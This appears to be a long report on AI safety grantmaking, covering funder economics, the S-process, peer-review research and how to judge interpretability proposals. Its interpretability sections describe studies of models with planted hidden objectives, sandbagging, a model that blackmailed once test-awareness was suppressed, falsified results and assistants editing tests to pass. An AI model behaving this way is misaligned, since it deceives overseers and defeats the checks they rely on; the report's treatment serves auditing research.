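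Suppose solving problem P is worth 1,000 units and the world spends $10 million a year on it. Solving problem Q is worth 3,000 units, and the world spends $300 million a year on it. Doubling the spending on either problem would solve a fifth of it. An extra $1 million raises spending on P by 10%, which is worth about 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 units. The same money raises spending on Q by a third of one percent, which is worth about 2 units. The extra $1 million therefore does about ten times as much good if it goes to P, even though solving Q is worth three times as much.

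Of the estimates of importance, neglectedness and tractability, the tractability estimate is usually the least reliable. A problem may be neglected because nobody has noticed it, or because those who tried to solve it made no progress. If doubling the funding would solve only 1% of the problem, the advantage of its being neglected disappears. The three criteria help funders choose which problems to focus on, but a proposal on an important and neglected problem can still come from a team that is unable to carry it out.

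### Estimating counterfactual impact

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. To estimate it, an evaluator has to ask who else might fund the project and how they would otherwise spend the money.

Suppose a project is worth 10 units and has a 60% chance of getting the same money from another funder. If this donor pays, there is a 40% chance that the project happens only because of the grant, and a 60% chance that the grant frees the other funder's money for its next-best project, worth, say, 6 units. The expected gain is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 units, so a project worth 8 units that nobody else would support is slightly better. If the other funder would have left the freed money unspent, the first project's expected gain falls to 4 units.

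These probabilities are hard to estimate from outside, because a funding gap can have several causes. In the spring of 2026 a commenter on a recruitment post by Coefficient named five well-known organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Coefficient wouldn't discuss individual groups, but explained why an organisation it likes may still be short of money:

- The organisation wants more independence from Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer.
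- It could spend more usefully, but not usefully enough to beat Coefficient's other options.
- Its needs grew soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue.

Coefficient added that the organisation may also have just received a large grant that outsiders hadn't heard about. These cases call for different decisions from another donor. A gift to a group waiting in the queue may only bring forward money that was coming anyway, whereas a gift to a group that wants independence provides something Coefficient can't. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to which applicant. This would take little effort and improve both funders' estimates.

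### Too few grantmakers

A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, according to the same post. At about 1,800 working hours a year, $30 million is nearly $17,000 an hour. Coefficient says that when it hires one fewer person, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year. It often hires fewer people than planned, and it closed a call for proposals to free staff for work it considered more valuable.

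The commenter, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. That fund hires people part-time for a month or two, and they distribute millions of dollars using common-sense judgements. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or judging grants is so difficult that the fund does more harm than good.

Coefficient replied that its work differs from the fund's. As far as it knew, almost all of the fund's grants go to people who have applied. Many of Coefficient's new staff would look for gaps in the field, describe an organisation that could fill one and recruit a founder, which takes far more time per dollar than assessing applications. This is a reasonable answer for new organisations, but it doesn't explain why existing grantees wait in a queue. Part-time evaluators could probably handle some of their renewals, though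 they would know less about each grantee.

### Speed and accuracy

Coefficient Giving has also responded to the shortage by checking grants less. It requires only one sign-off beyond the lead investigator's, and it has shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants it calls "clearly above our bar". The clearest example is its approval of Tsimerman's $10 million in 12 days.

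Coefficient's announcement gives no figures on errors, so the cost of this speed has to be estimated. Suppose investigators recommend 100 grants of $1 million each, and ten are mistakes. One approver who catches 40% of mistakes leaves six. A second who catches 40% of those would leave 3.6, so removing the second approver lets through another $2.4 million of bad grants. If the second approval took two weeks, removing it also lets 100 projects start two weeks earlier, a total of almost four project-years.

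Dropping the second approver probably loses less than $2.4 million, since both approvers read the same write-up and tend to miss the same things. But a bad grant can do harm beyond the money it wastes, by discrediting a line of research or speeding up something dangerous. The value of starting early depends on how soon one expects transformative AI, so a funder who expects it within three years should accept more mistakes than one who expects it in thirty.

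The trade-off also depends on the size of the grant. A second opinion takes about as long for a $10 million grant as for a $100,000 one but protects a hundred times as much money, so skipping it makes little sense for a large grant unless the funder already knows the recipient well. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so his mathematical ability needed little investigation. The $10 million was also an initial grant, which gives Coefficient another chance to decide. Both facts reduce the risk, but neither is evidence that he can run an institute.

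Coefficient's best-known doubtful grant went to OpenAI in 2017. Another reader of the recruitment post called it "fairly terrible" in hindsight and argued that a public review of what went wrong would help more than hiring. Slower approval might not have prevented the grant, because the hard part was predicting what OpenAI would become.

### How the S-process works

Most funders combine their evaluators' opinions by discussion or by averaging scores. The S-process ("S" for simulation) instead lets each evaluator spend part of the money on paper, then uses software to combine the results. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. With the details in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the steps are:

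1. The funder, meaning the donor whose money is at stake, agrees on a group of evaluators, called recommenders. There were twelve in 2025, six of them in the main track and three each in tracks named Freedom and Fairness.
2. Each recommender gives every application a marginal utility function. This is a curve showing how much the next dollar would be worth, depending on how many dollars the applicant already has.
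3. The recommenders discuss the applications in a series of meetings and adjust their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, stating how much it is worth to let each of them direct the next dollar.
5. The software simulates many ways of dividing the money among the recommenders and shows which grants would result.
6. The funder makes final adjustments and decides the amounts.

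This example shows how the curves work. Two evaluators, each with $1 million to give, are considering three applicants, A, B and C. In the formulas, x is the amount an applicant has received so far, in millions of dollars.

Evaluator 1 values the next dollar at 10 − 10x for A, 8 − 10x for B and 3 − 3x for C, where x is the amount the proposal has already received, in millions of dollars. The first dollars go to A because Evaluator 1 values them most. When A has $0.2 million, its next dollar is worth 8, the same as B's first. From then on, Evaluator 1 divides the money equally between A and B until the budget runs out, with $0.6 million for A and $0.4 million for B. C gets nothing because its first dollar is worth only 3, while the next dollar for A or B is still worth 4.

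Evaluator 2 values A at 5 − 10x, B at 2 − 10x and C at 9 − 10x, and counts what Evaluator 1 has already given. A's next dollar is now worth 5 − 6 = −1 and B's is worth 2 − 4 = −2, so Evaluator 2 thinks both already have too much. C's value starts at 9 and reaches zero at $0.9 million, so Evaluator 2 gives C that amount and leaves $0.1 million unspent.

C received $0.9 million although Evaluator 1 would have given it nothing. In this method an applicant needs one enthusiast rather than a majority. The order also matters:

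| Who spends first | A | B | C | Unspent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluator 1 | $0.60M | $0.40M | $0.90M | $0.10M |
| Evaluator 2 | $0.75M | $0.55M | $0.70M | $0 |

If Evaluator 2 goes first, A gets $0.3 million and C gets $0.7 million. Evaluator 1 then adds $0.45 million to A and $0.55 million to B. Evaluator 2 has paid for part of A, which Evaluator 1 would have funded anyway.

### How the real procedure differs

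The real software reduces this problem by having the evaluators take turns. In past rounds, it allocated $1,000 on each evaluator's turn to the applicant that evaluator valued most. In this example, taking turns gives the same result as letting Evaluator 1 go first.

Real evaluators also don't have fixed budgets. The funder's curves determine how much money each one directs, and the funder can change the amounts at the end. If nobody wants to spend some of the money, the funder can keep it for a later round, so a grant has to be better than waiting.

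The fund also adds an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of all the recommenders' curves. In the example, its value for the first dollar would be 7.5 for A, 6 for C and 5 for B. This helps applicants whom many evaluators like moderately. In 2025, $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, came from this evaluator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, got $1.561 million of its $1.607 million from the three Freedom Track recommenders. The six main-track recommenders gave it the other $46,000, so a committee that needed a majority might have given it almost nothing.

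Applicants can also choose to receive some of their funding as a matching pledge, which the fund pays only if other donors give too. The algorithm favours those who do, because it counts the outside money. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, more than a quarter, depended on such matching and might never reach the recipients.

### The 2026 round

The fund expected its main 2026 round to recommend between $14 million and $28 million. It recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, according to Manifund. The fund had listed Tallinn as the only funder in its estimate, and Moskovitz's contribution explains much of the difference. But Tallinn's share alone, $34.10 million, was above the top of the range.

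| Source of the recommendations | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main Track | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | $10.40M |

The $31 million Freedom Track figure covers grants recommended by that track's recommenders, who may support applications from any track, so it doesn't measure funding for projects about freedom. In 2025 these recommenders directed $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million in total. A likely reason for the 2026 figure is that the two funders chose to follow those recommenders more than planned.

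Every round listed from late 2022 to 2024 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* ended above its estimated range. In early 2023, the total was $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. Applicants should therefore read the fund's estimates as cautious forecasts rather than budgets. The uncertainty is more awkward for recommenders, because someone who expects to direct $1 million will investigate differently from someone who expects to direct $10 million.

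The round also had problems unrelated to the total. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, and it declined some grants that evaluators had recommended. In September 2026 its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

Part of the confusion concerned an advisory panel of nine organisations. The company asked them to review 30 to 35 disputed proposals and give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. Early messages told evaluators that the panel voted on grants and could veto them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that the panel's opinions were never binding, blames confusion inside the company for the messages, and says that Ashkie takes responsibility. Manifund describes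 the panel as a response to the round's problems, but the fund's account suggests that it also helped to cause them.

Some check of this kind makes sense for the S-process. If a project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to be funded, a single evaluator's mistake can fund a harmful project, and adding evaluators makes such a mistake more likely. But applicants may find the panel hard to trust. Only four of its members have agreed to be named, evaluators see only the number of positive and negative opinions, and at least three members received recommendations from the fund in 2025, which is a conflict of interest. Applicants would be better protected if the company said before the round which kinds of grant it would refuse.

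### Choosing 33 of 581

Grantmaking.ai's round, by contrast, drew far more applications than it could fund. It screened out 143 of the 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91. The 33 winners were 5.7% of all applications, a slightly lower success rate than the Alignment Project's.

The hardest choice was among the 91 proposals that had a reviewer's support. If all the winners came from that group, 58 of the 91 got nothing. With an average grant of about $30,000, a funder can't spend weeks comparing proposals. The S-process would have asked each reviewer to estimate the value of giving each project another $10,000, which helps to divide money between projects of different sizes. For many small grants of similar size, the added precision is probably not worth the reviewers' time.

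### What research on science funding shows

Science agencies have chosen between proposals for much longer than AI safety funders, and researchers have tested how consistently they do it.

In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged, about half of which it had funded. The new reviewers would have reversed roughly a quarter of the decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by coin toss. They concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about as much on luck in the choice of reviewers as on the proposal and the applicant.

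Reviewers agree even less about strong proposals. *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier et al., 2018) recreated the review panels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Forty-three reviewers assessed 25 real applications, and their ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different ones. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the study shows that experts struggle to rank good proposals but doesn't test whether they can recognise bad ones.

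Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) found the same pattern in Australia when they resampled panel members' scores for 2,705 health research proposals. About 61% of the proposals would never have won funding and 9% always would have. For the remaining 29%, the result depended on which panel members scored them.

Review scores predict later results to some extent. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after accounting for the applicant's past record. The study covered only funded proposals, so it provides little evidence about what the rejected ones would have produced.

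These findings are the main argument for partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove weak proposals and a random draw picks winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants, and of the 126 who replied, 63% thought the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. Only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant. The survey measured whether applicants thought the lottery was fair, not whether it led to better research. A lottery's more certain benefits are that reviewers don't have to make distinctions they can't make reliably, and that personal connections can't influence the final step.

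A partial lottery would have suited grantmaking.ai's 91 endorsed proposals. It would work poorly for Coefficient's largest grants, because few organisations could use $70 million and they differ greatly. It would also be dangerous unless reviewers first removed every proposal that might do harm.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the terms of grants by comparing 73 biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly relied on ordinary NIH grants. The institute funds people rather than projects. It supports them for five years, reviews them leniently the first time and reduces the money gradually if it decides to stop. An NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project.

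After adjusting for differences between the groups, the institute's support increased publications by an estimated 39% and papers in the top 1% of citations by an estimated 96%. The institute's scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than their least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

The grants weren't assigned at random, so the institute may have recognised promise that the adjustments missed. It also gave its scientists generous resources as well as freedom. The study offers moderate support for long general grants to AI safety researchers who already have a strong record. It doesn't support giving newcomers five years of freedom, since everyone in the comparison was already successful. Citations are also a weaker measure in AI safety, where the intended result may be a safer product or a warning that a company acts on.

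The reliability studies apply better to AI safety because they concern the limits of expert judgement, and AI safety has fewer settled standards than health research. They suggest that funders should reject weak proposals with some confidence but put less trust in small differences in ranking among the rest. None of the studies tested the S-process or 12-day approvals.

### Checking results afterwards

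Funders most often check on a past grant when the grantee applies for renewal. The funder has private information and can stop paying, so grantees have a reason to answer its questions. But the reviewer may be the person who recommended the original grant. Projects that end quietly never apply for renewal, so a funder that learns only from renewals sees a sample skewed toward its successes.

Published retrospectives also let outsiders judge a funder's choices, but few funders publish them regularly. The Long-Term Future Fund's last written account of its grants covers May 2023 to March 2024. Its successor has promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026. Grantmaking.ai published a retrospective in August 2026, a month after its round closed. Readers can use it to review the selection procedure, but it came too soon to show what the 33 projects achieved.

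Anyone can use Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants collected from public sources, to see who else has funded an applicant, which helps in estimating counterfactual impact. Years later, the same search shows whether the grantee attracted more money. However, a grant missing from Trace may still have been made. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists an estimated $47 million in total giving but itemises only 9% of it. The rest appears mostly as lump sums with no named recipients.

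Manifund also makes an unusually bold claim about its own regrants. In August 2023, four of its regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund (2026) argues that if the grant had been a share in a company, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. This is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

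The same post lists other successes. A $2,500 grant gave Neuronpedia its first funding, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its interpretability tools. The post also lists $190,000 for a dataset that became a standard test of whether researchers can remove dangerous knowledge from models. Manifund asked the AI system Claude to rank all its regrants in hindsight, and six of Claude's top eight appear in the post.

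Manifund wrote the list of best grants to raise money, and the list can't show how good the average grant was. Leaving out the failures matters less for the 53-fold claim, because the $5.2 million already includes their cost. If Timaeus really was worth $7.6 million to the public, the programme paid for itself even if every other grant achieved nothing.

The valuation is the weaker part of the argument because it treats money raised as a measure of good done. Resolution's $160 million reflects what Coefficient expects the organisation to achieve, not what it has achieved. The calculation also gives Manifund's grant full credit for its share of Timaeus. If another funder would have started the group a few months later, the grant's counterfactual impact was to start it those few months earlier.

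One great success is weak evidence that a funder is good at choosing grants. Suppose each grant has a 2% chance of producing 50 times its cost in value and is otherwise worth nothing. On average the grants only break even, but a funder who makes 50 of them has a 64% chance of at least one such success.

Testing whether regranting beats other methods requires a comparison group. Manifund could compare all its 2023 regrants with grants of similar size that the Long-Term Future Fund made that year, and ask judges who don't know the funder to rate the results. Grantmaking.ai could run a better test by following its 33 winners and the 58 endorsed applicants who apparently got nothing, and checking after two years how many in each group had done the work they proposed. The winners may have been stronger from the start, so the gap between the groups would probably exaggerate what the money achieved.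 In a second round, a lottery among endorsed proposals would remove that bias at almost no cost.

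## Judging an interpretability proposal

An interpretability project can produce feature labels and diagrams that look like explanations whether or not they are correct. Reviewers therefore have to ask how the results could be used. Funders mostly hope to detect hidden or deceptive behaviour that ordinary testing misses, to explain a model well enough to predict its behaviour in new situations, or to correct one fault without causing others.

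### What two funders asked for

Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals in 2025 listed 21 research areas, seven of them under "model transparency". Open Philanthropy most wanted researchers to use a model's internals for realistic tasks, such as steering the model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. It admitted that interpretability had rarely beaten black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It still invited basic work, including benchmarks and new ways of finding what a model's activations represent.

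Schmidt Sciences ran a narrower pilot in 2026 for tools that detect deceptive behaviour in a model or steer the model away from it. The tools had to outperform methods that don't use the model's weights. Schmidt may invest much more if the pilot makes real progress.

| | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grant | $50,000–$5M | $300,000–$1M |
| Length | Usually 6 months to 2 years for a single project | 1–3 years |
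| Scope | Seven areas, from monitoring to small artificial models | Detecting and reducing deception |
| Discouraged or excluded | Higher bar for designing more transparent models | Interpretability with no clear use against deception; general auditing tools |

Some research that the pilot excludes could fit Schmidt's companion call. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two sizes of award for that call, one of up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to over $5 million.

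Schmidt describes deception as a contradiction between what a model outputs and what it "internally represents to be true". This is a sensible target, but it is hard to test in an ordinary model because researchers must already know what the model represents as true, which is what the new tools are supposed to reveal. A convincing proposal needs cases where researchers know the answer in some other way, for example because they trained the model to deceive.

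In late November 2026, Schmidt Sciences' home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, listed 28 new AI fellows and $10 million for AI and the humanities under news, but still no interpretability awards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the argument over what to fund concerns one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each word, a layer of a language model produces a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the model stores many more than 4,000 concepts as overlapping patterns. An SAE is a small, separate network trained to separate these patterns. It turns the 4,000 numbers into a longer list of perhaps 16,000 "features", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original numbers from the few that are not zero.

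In symbols, x is the original list, f the list of features and x̂ the rebuilt list:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to make this quantity as small as possible:

(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second rewards using few features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy. Most designs involve this tradeoff. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. If the texts all contain questions, they might call it a question feature.

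Researchers can train an SAE without specifying what to look for, so it might reveal something no one suspected. A linear probe, the usual simple alternative, needs labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Researchers then train a weighted sum of the activations to separate them. A probe takes little compute to train, but it can detect only what the labels describe.

Researchers don't know a real model's true features, so they usually judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds the model's activations and how well another AI system can describe the features it finds. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that, in many settings, SAEs scored about as well on these measures for models with random weights, which had learned nothing, as for trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and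 colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter. Still, better scores on the usual measures are not enough to show that a proposed method will find real features.

### Google DeepMind's test and the reply

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. They expected a detector based on a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar examples better, because it would rely on the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns.

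The linear probe did better. Given one harmful and one harmless request picked at random from the unfamiliar set, it scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. Detectors using five or more SAE features came close but transferred less well than the probe, contrary to the team's prediction. Retraining the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. After this and other disappointing results, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority.

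The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. A detector could have scored well by spotting punctuation. The team removed such clues before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports using simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets.

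Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe at this task, because researchers had plenty of labelled examples. He expects interpretability to help most where such examples are hard to get. Suppose a model guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies partly on gender. Researchers could find the gender features and switch them off without collecting biographies that separate gender from occupation.

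That argument makes sense, but the example was easier than it looked, since deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder cases. For funders, SAEs remain a reasonable tool for exploring data and suggesting hypotheses, but a proposal that depends on an SAE for the final answer needs a direct comparison with a simpler method.

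### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers can test their tools on a model with a planted secret because they already know the answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that rewards answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth team failed to find it when it could only send the model questions and read its answers.

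This is evidence for giving auditors more access, but weak evidence for interpretability. The successful teams had the training data and the weights, the fourth team had neither, and the data may have mattered more. Marks later acknowledged that a simple search of the training data by meaning was a strong alternative to SAEs in this game. Four teams and one model are also too few to compare methods.

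Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger version with an AI investigator instead of human teams. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to train each behaviour and then two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

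With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool made the model continue varied raw texts written by another AI system, instead of answering as a chatbot. This method requires no access to activations, but many commercial services wouldn't allow it.

Tools that read or altered activations helped less, and SAEs added little overall. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools of this kind raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they slightly lowered it. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

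Averages hide some useful cases. One group of models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. In one version, chat alone found the bias in 1 of 16 runs, adding SAEs raised that to 8, and two black-box tools reached 15. A funder who saw only the rise from 1 to 8 would think much better of SAEs than one who also saw the black-box result.

In another case, the SAE pointed to competitive programming problems. This was a useful clue because the model cheated on impossible coding tasks, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have used the clue better, so the results may understate what some tools could do in expert hands. The experiment also used mainly one base model and planted each behaviour deliberately, which may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges in ordinary training.

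Black-box tools don't always perform best. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models trained to underperform on purpose.

### Reading words the model has not written

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the "Jacobian lens" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method turns activations into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, now or later, and doesn't use SAEs.

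To build the lens, the researchers make use of a mathematical quantity called the Jacobian, which measures how a small change at one layer affects the model's final layer. They average it over a thousand texts to get a matrix, J. For an activation h, the lens computes

word scores = W × norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. Averaging over many texts removes effects that are peculiar to one context.

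When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is better evidence than a plausible label because they changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect.

The same method cast doubt on a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a staged scenario, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). A company deciding whether to trust a good test result would want to know this. The experiment doesn't show how the model would behave in a real office, since suppressing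 patterns may have other effects.

Most of the auditing examples are individual cases. In one, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as Claude Opus 4.6 typed falsified results, but judging this evidence requires knowing how often the word also appears during honest work. The lens mainly reads concepts that fit in a single vocabulary item.

Anthropic published outside reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind interpretability team, reproduced the core findings on another developer's open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses during audits, with many false alarms. His replication strengthens the case for funding the method because the evidence no longer comes from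 only one company's model, but the method's advantage over black-box auditing still needs measuring.

### A review procedure

These experiments suggest four checks for anyone reviewing a proposal:

1. Name the decision that the result would inform, who would make it, and what they would do differently.
2. Compare the method with the best simple alternatives, including at least one that needs no access to the model's internals, and give each a similar amount of effort.
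3. Test it on cases that the developers of the method have not seen and whose answers somebody else knows. Include harmless cases, to count false alarms.
4. Repeat the test on a larger model without redesigning the method for it.

Suppose a university team asks for $600,000 over two years to detect coding assistants that hide their failures, for example by editing a test and then reporting that it passed. The team plans to train an SAE on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and look for features linked to deception. It promises a catalogue of these features and a set of striking examples.

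The catalogue wouldn't inform any particular decision, so the reviewer asks who would use it. The team replies that a company could use the features to choose which coding sessions its staff should inspect. Suppose the company handles 100,000 sessions a week, 200 of which involve deception, and its staff have time to inspect 1,000. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure, since a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate. A better measure is how many of the 200 deceptive sessions are among the 1,000 the detector ranks most suspicious.

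The team should compare its SAE with a linear probe and with a second language model that simply reads each session. Imagine the results are:

| Method | Deceptive sessions found, out of 200 |
|---|---:|
| Language model reading the session | 120 |
| SAE features | 130 |
| Linear probe | 140 |

The SAE beats the method that needs no access to the weights, so it would pass the test in Schmidt's call. But the company would still do better to use the probe. The SAE would be worth adding only if it found sessions that the other two missed.

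For the third check, the team could train 20 models to hide failures and leave 20 similar ones honest. It should use several training methods, since AuditBench's tools worked well on some kinds of model and badly on others. Another group should create some of the models and keep secret which ones hide failures. At least one kind of deception should appear only in the final test, because otherwise the detector may have learned the details of the examples instead of anything general about deception.

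Twenty deceptive models are enough to reveal a large advantage but not a small one. If the SAE identified 12 and the probe 9, that would be weak evidence that the SAE is better, because two equally good methods with independent errors would differ by three or more about 40% of the time.

Finally, the team should repeat the test on a model with about 70 billion parameters. The budget has to include the extra computing. The team should also state in its plan whether it will publish the detector, because a developer could train a model to evade a published detector.

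The original proposal fails the first two checks and doesn't address the others. The idea is still worth testing, so a funder could reasonably offer $250,000 for a first year of comparisons on the small model. The other $350,000 would follow if the SAE found deception that the simpler methods missed. If it didn't, the funder should still pay for a few months to write up the failure, which could save other groups from repeating it.

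### Should basic research have to pass?

The procedure would reject much early research if applied strictly, because a new method often performs worse than an old one that many people have refined. Open Philanthropy's reason for funding such work anyway was that many current safety techniques rely on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers, so they may fail as systems become more capable. A more principled understanding might still hold, but fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques.

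Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains why his team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work it can test on current models. He cites research on whether Claude recognises tests, in which simple changes to activations worked better than complex methods. Researchers also find out sooner that an idea is failing when they work on practical tasks. Marks is more hopeful about sparse autoencoders, but doubts that complete and exact explanations would be worth much more than rough ones. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should already be useful.

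The strongest reason to continue some long-term work is that black-box methods may not stay adequate. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, as the blackmail experiment suggests, and more capable models will probably recognise more tests. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticises present SAEs but still considers it reasonable for a researcher with a promising direction to pursue more ambitious versions.

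How to divide the money depends largely on how soon the funder expects dangerous systems. A funder who expects them within about three years should spend most of an interpretability budget on methods that can already pass the four checks, because a theory that matures in 2040 would come too late. A funder with a longer horizon can afford more basic research, provided it has some intermediate test. The artificial data in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment provides one. A new method that recovered 60% of the known features in that data, where current SAEs recover 9%, would be worth funding even before anyone had found a use for it.

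## Paying for shared research tools, models and computing

Most interpretability proposals rely on software, models and computing that others built. Funders often overlook these shared resources, though losing them can stop many projects at once.

### Why shared tools are short of money

Suppose 100 research groups each need to run experiments inside a large open-weight model, and each rents a server with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for 500 hours a year. At the illustrative price used earlier, $2.50 per chip-hour, each group pays $10,000, and together they pay $1 million. The chips sit idle for most of that time while researchers read results or fix code. If the chips are busy for only a tenth of the time, the 100 groups together need 5,000 server-hours a year, which one server could supply, since it provides 8,760. A shared service with two engineers might cost $520,000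 a year, about half what the groups pay separately.

No single group saves more than $10,000 from the service, so none would fund it alone, and each is best off using it free while others pay. Charging for access would help cover the cost, but it would turn away the students and small groups who need the service most.

Academic incentives make the problem worse. Researchers can publish a paper when they build a tool, but the years of repairs after software updates rarely lead to another. Grant competitions also reward novelty, which puts proposals to maintain existing tools at a disadvantage.

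A funder may have to support seven different things, and all of them keep costing money after launch:

| Part | Continuing cost |
|---|---|
| Code | Repairs when other software changes |
| Hosted models | Replacing models as they go out of date |
| Trained analysis components, such as sparse autoencoders | Training new ones for each new model |
| Datasets | Storage and downloads |
| Computing | Electricity, repairs and eventual replacement |
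| Documentation | Rewriting tutorials after each major release |
| User support | Staff time to answer questions |

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides most of these parts. It hosts large open-weight models on shared servers, so a researcher with a laptop can read and change the models' activations. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University in Boston $9 million for NDIF, as the university announced on 2 May 2024 (Northeastern University, 2024). The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois supplies the computing. A network of 63 universities and colleges helps with training, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*.

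NSF releases the money in stages. According to HigherGov, a site that tracks public funding, the agreement runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF first committed $1.61 million and had raised this to $6.19 million by August 2025. NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager alongside five professors. It also asks users to cite its paper and report their own publications so it can track its impact. But those citations credit the paper's original authors and do little for an engineer who joins later to fix bugs.

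### How an experiment runs

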